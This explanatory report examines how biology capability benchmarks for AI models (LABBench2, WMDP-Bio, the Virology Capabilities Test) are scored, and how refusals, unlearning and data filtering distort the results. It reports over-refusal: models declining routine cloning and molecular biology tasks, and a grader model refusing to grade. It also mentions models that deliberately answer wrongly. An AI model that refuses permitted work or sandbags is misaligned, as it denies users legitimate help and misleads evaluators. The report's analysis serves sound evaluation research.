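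*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark in Arctic science, tests whether a model declines to answer at the right moments. Some of its questions include the correct option, and others have only wrong ones. Declining the first kind is a false abstention, and declining the second is an appropriate abstention. But this distinction doesn't show whether a false abstention comes from ignorance or caution. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, a concentration of declined items in sensitive topics, or a run with the safeguards off.

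### Open answers and verifiers in LABBench2

By early 2026, models had come close to the maximum score or passed the human scores on some LAB-Bench categories. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* places the benchmark in the "chatbot" era, before models routinely searched the web and ran code, although developers kept using it afterwards. LAB-Bench's creators, most of whom now work at the company Edison Scientific, replaced it with *LABBench2*.

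The paper reports 1,912 tasks, and the earlier announcement of *LABBench2* reported 1,892. Both totals include each figure and table question three times, once for each way of delivering the figure or table, so the number of distinct questions is closer to 1,500. The announcement lists 11 categories, two of which cover figures and tables. The table below shows the other nine, with the best mean score for each on the *LABBench2* leaderboard in August 2026.

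| Category | Tasks | What the model has to find or produce | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrialQA | 120 | A detail from one clinical trial | 93.3% |
| PatentQA | 121 | A detail from one patent | 90.9% |
| SourceQualQA | 150 | The reason experts excluded a study from a review | 90.0% |
| LitQA3 | 168 | A detail from one research paper | 85.1% |
| ProtocolQA2 | 125 | The error planted in a protocol | 61.6% |
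| DbQA2 | 86 | A record in a specialised database | 45.3% |
| SeqQA2 | 400 | The result of an operation on a sequence | 44.2% |
| SuppQA2 | 125 | A detail from a paper's supplementary files | 36.8% |
| CloningQA | 14 | A complete plan for a cloning experiment | 35.7% |

LABBench2 has no answer options. For most categories, a second model compares the response with the expert's answer. This works well when the answer is a number from a trial record. It is less reliable for SourceQualQA, where a model could name a real flaw in a study and still be marked wrong because the expert panel listed a different one.

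Unlike multiple choice, open answers also let a model list every possible cause, and the grader may accept one of them. The instructions for ProtocolQA2 therefore ask for a single important error. OpenAI had earlier made its own open-response version of the original ProtocolQA for its safety tests.

Many sequence tasks have more than one right answer, so LABBench2 grades them with verifiers. PCR, for instance, requires two primers, which are short pieces of DNA that mark where copying starts and ends. Hundreds of primer pairs might work for the same gene, so the verifier simulates PCR with the model's primers and checks the outcome. In CloningQA, the model writes its full plan, with every reagent and step, in a small formal language that a program can parse and simulate.

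A verifier of this kind measures something closer to useful work than a multiple-choice question does. It is also stricter, because one wrong letter in a sequence of 3,000 can make an otherwise sensible plan fail the check, even though a biologist would usually catch the error with ordinary software before ordering any DNA.

### The fall of 26 to 46 points

To check that LABBench2 was harder, its creators ran the same models on both benchmarks and compared scores in the categories that appear in both. Every model scored lower on LABBench2 in every shared category, by 26 to 46 percentage points.

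Removing the options accounts for some of this. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random among *m* options, its multiple-choice accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. A model that knows half of the answers would score 62.5% with four options and 50% without them, a loss of 12.5 points. Even a model that knew nothing would lose only 25 points, less than the smallest drop observed. But the true effect of the format could be larger than this formula suggests, because models eliminate implausible options instead of guessing blindly, and seeing the right answer in the list gives them a hint.

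The rest must come from the tasks. ProtocolQA2 uses longer protocols, some of them unpublished. DbQA2 asks for obscure records from 43 data sources, which the designers chose partly by analysing where 1,000 recent papers had stored or obtained their data. The original FigQA gave the model the figure, whereas the default version of FigQA2 provides neither the figure nor the paper, so the model has to find the paper itself. The difference of 26 to 46 points reflects all these changes together, and nobody has measured how much each one contributes. The second benchmark is harder, but the difference doesn't show that the models' earlier scores were mostly luck.

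Cloning is the clearest example of a change in the ability tested. The original scenarios asked about one narrow aspect of a cloning project, and FutureHouse thought a model with high accuracy on them would probably be a valuable assistant to molecular biologists. Models then surpassed the human score. Producing a whole plan that passes simulation, as CloningQA requires, proved much harder than answering a question about one, and the best model solved about five tasks in 14.

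### Figures as images, in papers or to be found

FigQA2 and TableQA2 isolate one of these changes. The model receives the figure or table as an image, or receives the full paper as a PDF, or receives only the question and has to find the paper. The best scores on the *LABBench2* leaderboard were:

| What the model receives | FigQA2 | TableQA2 |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 66.3% | 95.0% |
| The full paper | 64.4% | 88.0% |
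| Only the question | 42.6% | 70.0% |

All three figure scores are from GPT-5.2, so that column compares the same model across tasks. Its score fell only two points when the figure was inside a full paper, which is well within the noise for 101 questions. It fell another 22 points when the model had to find the paper. If finding the paper and reading the figure are roughly independent, GPT-5.2 found the right paper about two-thirds of the time (42.6/64.4).

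A developer could therefore correctly report either 66% or 43% for the same model on the same figure questions. The higher score measures figure reading, while the lower one also measures search, so it would fall if the search tool became worse, even if the model did not change.

### Tools and the order of the models

The leaderboard lists a base version of each model and a version with tools, mainly web search and code execution. Each score is an average over the subsets that the model ran.

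| Model | Base | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 60.9% | 26.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.2% | 58.3% | 20.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% | 56.4% | 16.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | 51.9% | 17.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.5% | 47.1% | 14.6 points |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first without tools and third with them, while GPT-5.2 rose from fourth to first. In these results, the model that knew the most biology was not the one that completed the most research tasks.

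The difference column makes the effect of tools look more precisely known than it is. The variants with tools also used a high reasoning-effort setting, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking. They ran 14 of the 15 subsets, while most base versions ran all 15. (The leaderboard calls this figure coverage, which is unrelated to LAB-Bench's coverage.) But even if GPT-5.2 had scored zero on the missing subset, its average with tools would have been 56.8%, still 22 points above its base score.

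Tools change what an item tests, and the change differs by category. Without search, a LitQA3 question tests whether the model remembers a detail from one paper. With search, it tests whether the model can find and read that paper. To calculate GC content, a model without tools has to count letters, which language models do badly, while a model with tools can write a line of code. *LABBench2* describes tool use as a "great equalizer" on sequence and cloning tasks because it brings the models' scores closer together.

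Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) found something similar on the original LAB-Bench, which Meta used in safety tests of an open-weight coding model and three comparison models. Without tools, all four scored below the human experts on LitQA2, ProtocolQA and SeqQA. LitQA2 scores rose sharply once the models could query a literature-search system, and this was the only one of the three tests on which any model reached the expert level. Meta warns that good tools may mask differences between models. The search system also contained only the papers that the LitQA2 questions were about, so the models searched a small library instead of the whole biology literature. This makes the test closer to LABBench2's full-paper mode than to an open search.

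### Databases, supplements and file types

Search helps more with some tasks than with others. LitQA3 and SuppQA2 both begin with finding a paper, but the best score is 85.1% on LitQA3 and 36.8% on SuppQA2. The LABBench2 paper suggests that the variety of supplementary files may explain the lower score, since the answer may be in a spreadsheet, a PDF or a figure. A model can find the right article and still fail to open the attachment that contains the answer.

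DbQA2 is about as hard. GPT-5.2 scored 7% without tools, which is unsurprising because the designers chose records that a model was unlikely to have memorised. The best score was 45.3%. The model has to know which database to consult, use its interface and identifiers, and tell the right entry from others with similar names. The score doesn't show which of these steps failed. It also doesn't separate them from cases where the search tool cannot operate the database's query page, which have little to do with the model's knowledge of databases.

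SeqQA2 and CloningQA also vary how the model gets the sequence. The tester can put it in the prompt, attach it as a file, or have the model retrieve it. Models usually do slightly better with the sequence in the prompt than in a file, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better on cloning tasks with a file. Those sequences often exceed 3,000 letters, and a program can read a file directly, while a model copying the letters from its prompt may drop one. All models did very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence, even with tools.

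GPT-5.2 Pro's scores in file mode were artificially low because the model could not accept the necessary file types through OpenAI's API. The explanation appears in a caption in the paper. Anyone who copied the scores without it would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's more expensive model was bad at handling DNA.

Scores also differ widely between skills, which the averages don't show. SeqQA2 has 20 task types with 20 variants each. Models did well at scoring how closely two sequences match but badly at designing primers or locating a particular amino acid, tasks that depend on picking out a short stretch exactly. Because the variants of a type share a template, the 400 tasks provide less independent evidence than 400 unrelated tasks would.

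### Refusals in a rerun of GPT-5.2

Generality Labs adapted *LABBench2* for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Its June 2026 report compares six of GPT-5.2's scores with the original ones, and all six were within one standard error of the originals. On LitQA3 with tools, for example, GPT-5.2 scored 79.9%, compared with 81.5% originally. This agreement suggests that the harness and grading are reliable, but it does not show that the tasks measure what they are meant to measure.

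On CloningQA, both scores were 28.6%, or four of 14 tasks. In the rerun, however, GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the tasks on biosecurity grounds. If it declined six, it answered eight and got half of them right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 8 / 14 | 57% |
| Accuracy on answered tasks | 4 / 8 | 50% |
| End-to-end score | 4 / 14 | 29% |
| Highest possible score without refusals | (4 + 6) / 14 | 71% |

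*LABBench2* attributes the weak results on cloning largely to fragile handling of long, exact sequences. That is plausible, and the model failed half of the tasks it answered. But more than half of the ten tasks it didn't solve were refusals, which the 28.6% score doesn't distinguish from wrong answers. Joining pieces of DNA is routine in molecular biology, so many of these were probably over-refusals, though that depends on what the tasks asked for. The original run may well have contained similar refusals, since the same model got the same score.

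With only 14 tasks, GPT-5.2's score has a standard error of 12.5 points, so it is weak evidence of the model's skill in any case. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on cloning in June 2026 with 42.9%. In August, when the ranking used mean scores, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 35.7%, a difference equal to one task.

The model that grades the answers can also refuse. In the rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the open responses and refused to grade nine of the 168 on LitQA3 and two of the 125 on ProtocolQA2. The testers left these unscored. Counting the nine as errors would have lowered GPT-5.2's LitQA3 score from 79.9% to 75.6% because of safeguards in another company's model, even though GPT-5.2 had answered the questions.

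### Scores from developers in 2026

Developers now report much higher LABBench2 scores than the leaderboard does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports 82.1% for that model and 76.1% to 81.2% for the three other models with scores in its table. The highest average on the leaderboard is 60.9%, and combining the best score from any listed model on each subset would give only 67.3%.

Some of the difference is surely progress, since the leaderboard's five models date from late 2025 and early 2026, but some could come from settings. The average of the leaderboard's best scores across the 11 categories is about 4 points higher when the model is given figures and tables as images than when it has to find them. That is more than the gap between the top three models in Google DeepMind's table. Weighting also matters, because in an average that counts every subset equally, the 14 cloning tasks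 count as much as the 400 sequence tasks, and a single cloning task moves the total by about half a point.

Some developers run only part of the suite. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* uses only LABBench2's database and sequence questions, which are among the hardest, so a total from those two categories cannot be compared with a total from all 11. The questions are also public, so a model with web search might find the answers. To make LABBench2 scores comparable, developers would have to state the subsets, delivery mode, tools and reasoning setting they used, and how many tasks the model or the grader refused.

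## WMDP-Bio and the difference between missing knowledge and refusal

WMDP-Bio is the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a way for developers to estimate how much a model knows about hazardous subjects and for researchers to test unlearning, which means training a model to lose knowledge it already has. A low score is the desired result in both uses, so it matters why the score is low.

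### What the questions cover

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities collaborated on WMDP. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The full benchmark, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry, cost more than $200,000. The biology section has 1,520 questions in the paper, but 1,273 in the public set that later studies use. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

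Publishing questions that test dangerous knowledge would help the people the benchmark is meant to guard against. Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about knowledge that leads to, is related to or forms part of the dangerous knowledge, including virology, the history of biological weapons and the viral vectors used in gene therapy. They removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and kept them private to check whether scores on the public questions matched scores on the sensitive ones. Two models had similar accuracy on both sets, before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP-Bio as a proxy, but the comparison covered only two models, and the private questions may share the public ones' quirks because both sets came from the same writing process.

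Like Ho and Berg, Li and colleagues consider a low score reassuring but a high score ambiguous, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan. However, a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer the questions instead of refusing.

### How unlearning lowers the score

The WMDP paper also introduced an unlearning method called CUT. It works on activations, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads a text. CUT compares the activations for a prompt telling the model that it is an expert in a hazardous subject with those for a prompt telling it that it is a novice. The difference is a direction that roughly represents not knowing the subject. Training then minimises

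loss = forget loss + *α* · retain loss

The forget loss is small when the activations on papers about hazardous biology have moved in the novice direction, and the retain loss is small when the activations on Wikipedia text have not changed. *α* sets the balance between the two losses.

Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP-Bio, while its score on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The larger Yi-34B fell from 76.3% to 30.9% on WMDP-Bio and lost about four points on MMLU. The method was not very precise, since Zephyr also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology.

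A score near chance could mean the knowledge was gone, or only that it no longer reached the model's answers. Li and colleagues checked this by training a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's activations, and the classifier did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that defeat safeguards. It extracted answers from the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The search used just one biology question and one cybersecurity question, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CUT does not stop someone with a copy of the model from teaching it the material again.

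### Two scores from one model

Zephyr's 29.3% cannot include any refusals, because Li and colleagues always took one of the letters A, B, C or D as the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word before it writes anything, and they picked whichever of the four letters had the highest probability.

Suppose a model that is about to refuse a question puts 91% of the probability on words that begin a refusal, 5% on B, 2% on A, and 1% each on C and D. Option-probability scoring records the answer as B. If B is correct, the model gets the point, even though a user asking the same question would have received a refusal.

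The alternative is to let the model write a response and then look for its chosen letter in the text. A refusal contains no letter, so it scores zero, while a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

The two methods can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 answers and guesses the other 40, for an expected score of 70%. Suppose it also refuses some of the questions, and that these are no harder for it on average than the rest.

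| Questions refused | Score from option probabilities | Score from generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 30 | 70% | 49% |
| 64 | 70% | 25% |
| 90 | 70% | 7% |

With 64 refusals, the model scores the same on generated text as one that knows no biology and guesses every time. With 90, it scores far below chance. Ignorance alone rarely produces such a low score on a large test, so a tester who sees one should look for refusals or for answers that the grader failed to read. A model can also deliberately give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly.

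Option-probability scoring gives a model no chance to reason before answering, so it can understate what the model can work out. Refusal training may also distort the model's ranking of the four answer letters. Companies often do not give testers these probabilities, and none are produced if a classifier blocks the prompt. Scores for commercial models therefore usually come from generated text.

### Answering without the question

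High scores on WMDP-Bio can also mislead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open models the four answer options for each item without the question. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.7% of the time, and the other two scored 51.4% and 50.1%. Even always picking the longest option scores 46%.

An invented question about baking shows how this can happen. The question is why dough rises slowly in a cold kitchen, and the options are "The flour freezes", "The gluten dissolves", "The yeast dies" and "The yeast's enzymes work more slowly at low temperatures, so the dough produces less gas". Most people would choose the last option without seeing the question, because it is much longer than the others and is the only one that sounds like a true statement about baking.

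All three models chose the correct answer without seeing the question on 405 of the 1,273 items, or 31.8%. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 items aside and called the remaining 868 the robust set.

They also made a second version of the test in which the model never sees the options together. In this cloze format, the tester puts each option after the question in turn and calculates how probable the model finds it:

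option score = log probability of the option's text / length of the option

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by length keeps short options from winning just because they contain fewer words. The cloze set has 1,076 items because it leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without a visible list of options, such as those that include "all of the above".

### What the filtered models scored

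O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, needed these revised sets to test whether removing documents on hazardous biology from a model's training data would keep it from learning the subject. They trained models from scratch with 6.9 billion parameters, a small size by current standards, and removed such documents from the training data of some of them.

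The filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strong version removed everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weak version did the same in the main phase, but in a shorter final phase it used a classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. In tests, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but about half of what it flagged was other material, so a filter can be too broad in the same way as a refusal policy.

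| Item set | Items | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Solvable from the options alone | 405 | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Robust set | 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Cloze set | 1,076 | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The filtered models' cloze scores suggest that they kept very little hazardous knowledge, since both are within sampling error of chance. The score of about 40% on all items could give the false impression that they kept a fair amount. But the unfiltered model scored only 36.3% on the cloze set, so it did not have much hazardous knowledge to lose. The experiment shows that filtering works on a weak model, and the effect on a much stronger one could be different.

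Filtering lowered scores by 17 to 24 points on the items that models could solve from the options alone, compared with about 9 points on the robust set. If the models had solved those items purely from surface clues such as answer length, removing biology from their training should have made little difference. More likely, a model trained on some biology can often pick out the one true statement among four. Excluding all 405 items therefore discards some real evidence of knowledge along with the clues.

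The filters did little harm to general performance. The average score on four general tests was 56.1% without filtering, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one.

### Never learned, suppressed or declined

The filtered models had not gone through the chat training in which developers usually teach refusals, so refusal is an unlikely cause of their low scores. O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether filtering had made the models less familiar with multiple-choice questions. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keyword list flagged. Both gained about two points on the robust set, so the gap between them barely changed. The filtered model therefore probably scored low because it lacked the knowledge.

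The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge a model has already learned. Circuit breaking trains the model to scramble its activations when it reads text on a hazardous subject. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, it lowered WMDP-Bio scores slightly more than filtering did. Two further experiments showed how the filtered and circuit-broken models differed.

In one test, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well because they could read the answer in the abstract, even though they had never learned it. The models with circuit breaking did badly even with the abstract.

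The team also trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the suppressed knowledge returned. Filtered models also resisted direct training on papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, whereas earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred. No model resisted this training when it was combined with a supplied abstract.

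The first two rows of the table below summarise these experiments. The third gives the expected results for a model that knows the answers but has learned to refuse.

| Cause of the low score | Score from option probabilities | With the answer supplied in a passage | After training on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the material | Low | Rises | Stays low |
| Circuit breaking suppresses it | Low | Stays low | Rises |
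| The model declines to answer | High | Probably stays low | Often rises |

A model could score 25% on generated text either because it never learned the material or because it declines to answer, and the difference matters for safety as well as for measurement. If someone defeats its safeguards, a model that only declines still has all of its knowledge to reveal, whereas one that never learned the material has little, although a search tool could supply what it lacks.

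Most of these checks require the model's weights or output probabilities, which outside testers rarely have for commercial models. Without that access, a tester needs a version of the model with its safeguards turned off.

### A cheap proxy or a quiz

The best argument for WMDP-Bio is that anyone can download it, a program can grade it in minutes, and it works on models without chat training. A score of 75% on its 1,273 items has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, compared with about 19 points for the same score on GPQA Diamond's 19 biology questions. It is most useful for comparing a model before and after a change such as filtering, because both versions can use the same clues in the answer options.

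O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on hazardous biology to contain false information, then trained filtered models on the results. They expected the models' scores to fall, but the scores often rose. Since false text should not teach correct facts, they suspect that reading text in the style of biology papers made the models better at using clues in the test. If so, a model can gain a few points on WMDP-Bio without learning anything dangerous.

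The main objection is that the questions are too far from laboratory work, since knowing which virus has a certain property is a small part of being able to grow it. Ho and Berg think many of the questions resemble a science quiz, possibly because the benchmark's designers were thinking about unlearning rather than practical skill.

Scoring higher than human experts on WMDP-Bio is weak evidence of expertise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives an expert baseline of 60.5%, and every model it covers scored higher, including the small Qwen-2.5-7B with 73.5%. But Llama 3.3 70B came within six points of that baseline without seeing the questions.

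### RAND's wider comparison

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have tested models on a broader range of biological and chemical knowledge. Ho and Berg report that RAND has tested more than 30 language models across its analyses. According to Marshall and colleagues, the RAND researchers found that leading models have substantial expertise that could enable dual-use applications.

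Counting refusals as errors can only lower a score, so refusals do little to weaken this conclusion. They could still distort a ranking of the models.

In a later RAND report, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined which benchmark tasks were still informative. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Many tasks no longer were, but some still distinguished well between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

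A common version of the method for multiple-choice questions uses the formula

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*d*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *d* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The term *c* is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options. The formula assumes that no model can do worse than *c* on average, but a model that always refuses a question has no chance of getting it right. If newer models know more biology but also refuse more of it, a question that they refuse will seem to get harder as ability rises. An analyst who counted the refusals as errors might then discard the question as faulty, although the newer models may know the answer.

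## The Virology Capabilities Test and a laboratory trial with novices

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, tests whether a model can work out why a virology experiment failed, whereas WMDP-Bio mostly tests knowledge of facts about hazardous biology. Ho and Berg consider the VCT substantially more informative about biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because its questions depend on practical know-how that virologists seldom write down.

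Models have scored above the typical expert virologist on the VCT since early 2024. People mostly had to guess what this meant for laboratory work until the summer of 2025, when a randomised trial gave 77 novices access to leading models and 76 others only the internet. The group with models did not complete the main sequence of tasks more often than the internet-only group.

### How virologists wrote the questions

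According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was almost six years. Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

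Each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. An invented example shows a photograph of cells that have come loose from the bottom of their dish and gives five statements about the cause, two of them correct. A textbook would explain in general why cells come loose, but having seen the problem before and knowing which causes would make a dish look like the one in the photograph helps in choosing between the statements.

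SecureBio limited the test to practical methods with dual-use potential and closely related ones. It left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. A high score does not directly measure danger, since virologists routinely use these methods in legitimate research.

People rather than models screened the VCT questions, as with GPQA, so the initial scores were not artificially low, unlike those on Humanity's Last Exam.

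### Why a blind guess succeeds once in 32

Testers can present the questions with or without a list of answers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe the version with a list in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Each question has between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

A blind guesser has an even chance of judging any one statement correctly. The chance of getting five in a row right is

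(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3.1%

With four statements it is 1/16, or 6.3%, and with ten it is less than 0.1%, compared with 25% on an ordinary four-option question.

The rule also lowers the scores of people and models that know a lot. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *r*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a question with *n* statements right is

P(question correct) = *r*ⁿ

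A virologist who judged 90% of statements correctly would get only 59% of five-statement questions right. At 80%, she would get 33%.

Refusals are harder to detect on the VCT than on a large four-option test, where a score far below 25% points to them. On the VCT, a model that knows nothing scores about 3% and a model that refuses everything scores zero, so a tester who does not record refusals separately would find it hard to tell the two apart.

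### The expert score of 22.1%

For comparison, SecureBio gave each expert virologist a set of questions in the areas where they said they were most competent. The experts averaged 22.1%. According to Zhang and colleagues, experts answering questions in this format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

The figure seems very low for specialists working in their own areas, but the marking rule explains much of it. If every question had five statements, a score of 22.1% would correspond to judging about 74% of statements correctly. (Mistakes within a question probably cluster, since all the statements concern one experiment, and in that case the true share would be somewhat lower.)

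SecureBio also suggests that models may be reproducing something like the field's collective opinion, because they were trained on material from across the field. Each answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Virologists often solve problems by showing pictures of their cells to several colleagues, but the baseline did not allow this. Experts who could consult colleagues would presumably have scored higher.

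Some of the answer keys may be debatable. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers, and it acknowledged that expert knowledge may stop being a reliable standard for grading. No audit has estimated the share of debatable keys in the VCT, as audits have for Humanity's Last Exam, so nobody knows how far below 100% the highest achievable score is.

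### From o3 to the models of 2026

When SecureBio released the test in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 43.8%. It did better than 94% of the individual virologists on the sets of questions they had each answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%, placing them in the 81st and 75th percentiles. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, well before developers began selling models that reason at length. On the text-only questions, Justen found that o3 did about twice as well as expert virologists.

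These results are now out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, the highest score of any model it had tested by then. GPT-5.5 outscored every virologist who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had done earlier. Cheaper and more open models have also reached the expert level. Meta found that its open-weight coding model did about as well as the experts on the 101 text-only questions.

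| Test-taker | VCT score | Statements judged correctly, if every question had five |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, own areas | 22.1% | about 74% |
| o3, 2025 | 43.8% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release, 2026 | 52.0% | about 88% |

The last column makes the progress look more gradual. The score for o3 is almost double the experts' score, while its implied share of correct judgements is 11 points higher. The strict score is more relevant when one bad decision would ruin an experiment, whereas the share of correct judgements may matter more when a researcher can try one suggestion after another.

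SecureBio reports the 52.0% score with a margin of 0.3 points. That margin is too narrow to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is about 5.5 points either way for a test with 322 questions. The gap between GPT-5.5 and o3 is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but a lead of two or three points over another model would be weak evidence of greater skill in virology.

A SecureBio researcher's talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, describes many biology evaluations as nearly saturated. The Virology Capabilities Test is not, because the best model gets about half the questions right. But when models outscore every expert, comparing them with the human baseline no longer shows which model is better.

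### How SecureBio handles refusals

For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off the filter that screens biological content in its API, the service through which other software uses the model. SecureBio observed no refusals on the VCT, so the answer rate was 100% and the end-to-end score equaled the accuracy on answered items, at 52.0%. This makes the score an unusually direct measure of competence.

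A model can answer every question on a virology exam and still decline a direct request for help. Three SecureBio biologists had about 22 hours of open-ended conversation with the pre-release models and found that they often steered practical dual-use questions towards general advice. The filter was off in these conversations too, so this behavior came from the models themselves.

Refusals mattered much more on three related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has VCT-style questions about pathogens of particular concern, and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has similar questions about routine laboratory methods. World Class Biology has 96 open-response questions on very rare expert knowledge. For these tests, SecureBio compares models by their "refusal-corrected" scores, which measure accuracy on only the questions a model answered.

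Claude Opus 4 did better than GPT-5.5 on the pathogen questions it answered, but it refused more than 90% of the pathogen questions, so its true score on the whole test could be almost anything. It also refused more than half of the molecular biology questions. An expert panel had chosen the methods in those questions as essential for any molecular biology laboratory, so most of these refusals were presumably over-refusals.

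On World Class Biology the correction changes the order of the models. The end-to-end scores below follow from SecureBio's figures.

| Model | Share refused | Refusal-corrected score | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% | about 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% | about 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 4.9% | 53.2% | 51% to 53% |

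The last row gives a range because GPT-5.5's 53.2% could either leave out refusals or count them as errors. GPT-5.5 comes last of the four on the questions each model answered, but it passes GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 when refusals count as errors, so a developer could truthfully claim either progress or decline from the same runs. The corrected score is the better guide to competence only if the refused 16% of questions were about as hard as the rest, and SecureBio's figures do not show whether they were.

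SecureBio's 2025 announcement of the VCT did not include refusal rates, which makes the early scores harder to interpret, although refusals could only have lowered them.

### A trial with 153 novices

A good answer to a troubleshooting question helps someone who knows what to ask and can carry out the advice. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also help people with almost no laboratory experience. Active Site, the research organisation where most of the team works, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025.

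The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and about four-fifths were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums, and the 77 in the model group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use language models before learning which group they were in. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

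Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping cells alive, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. They knew the goal of each one and had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

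Hong and colleagues' primary endpoint, the main measure of success chosen in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

That interval is very wide because only nine of the 153 participants finished. The result is compatible with models making success much rarer or more than doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that models had no effect. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates that actually occurred, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

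The model group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The team divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group than of the other group reached the step.

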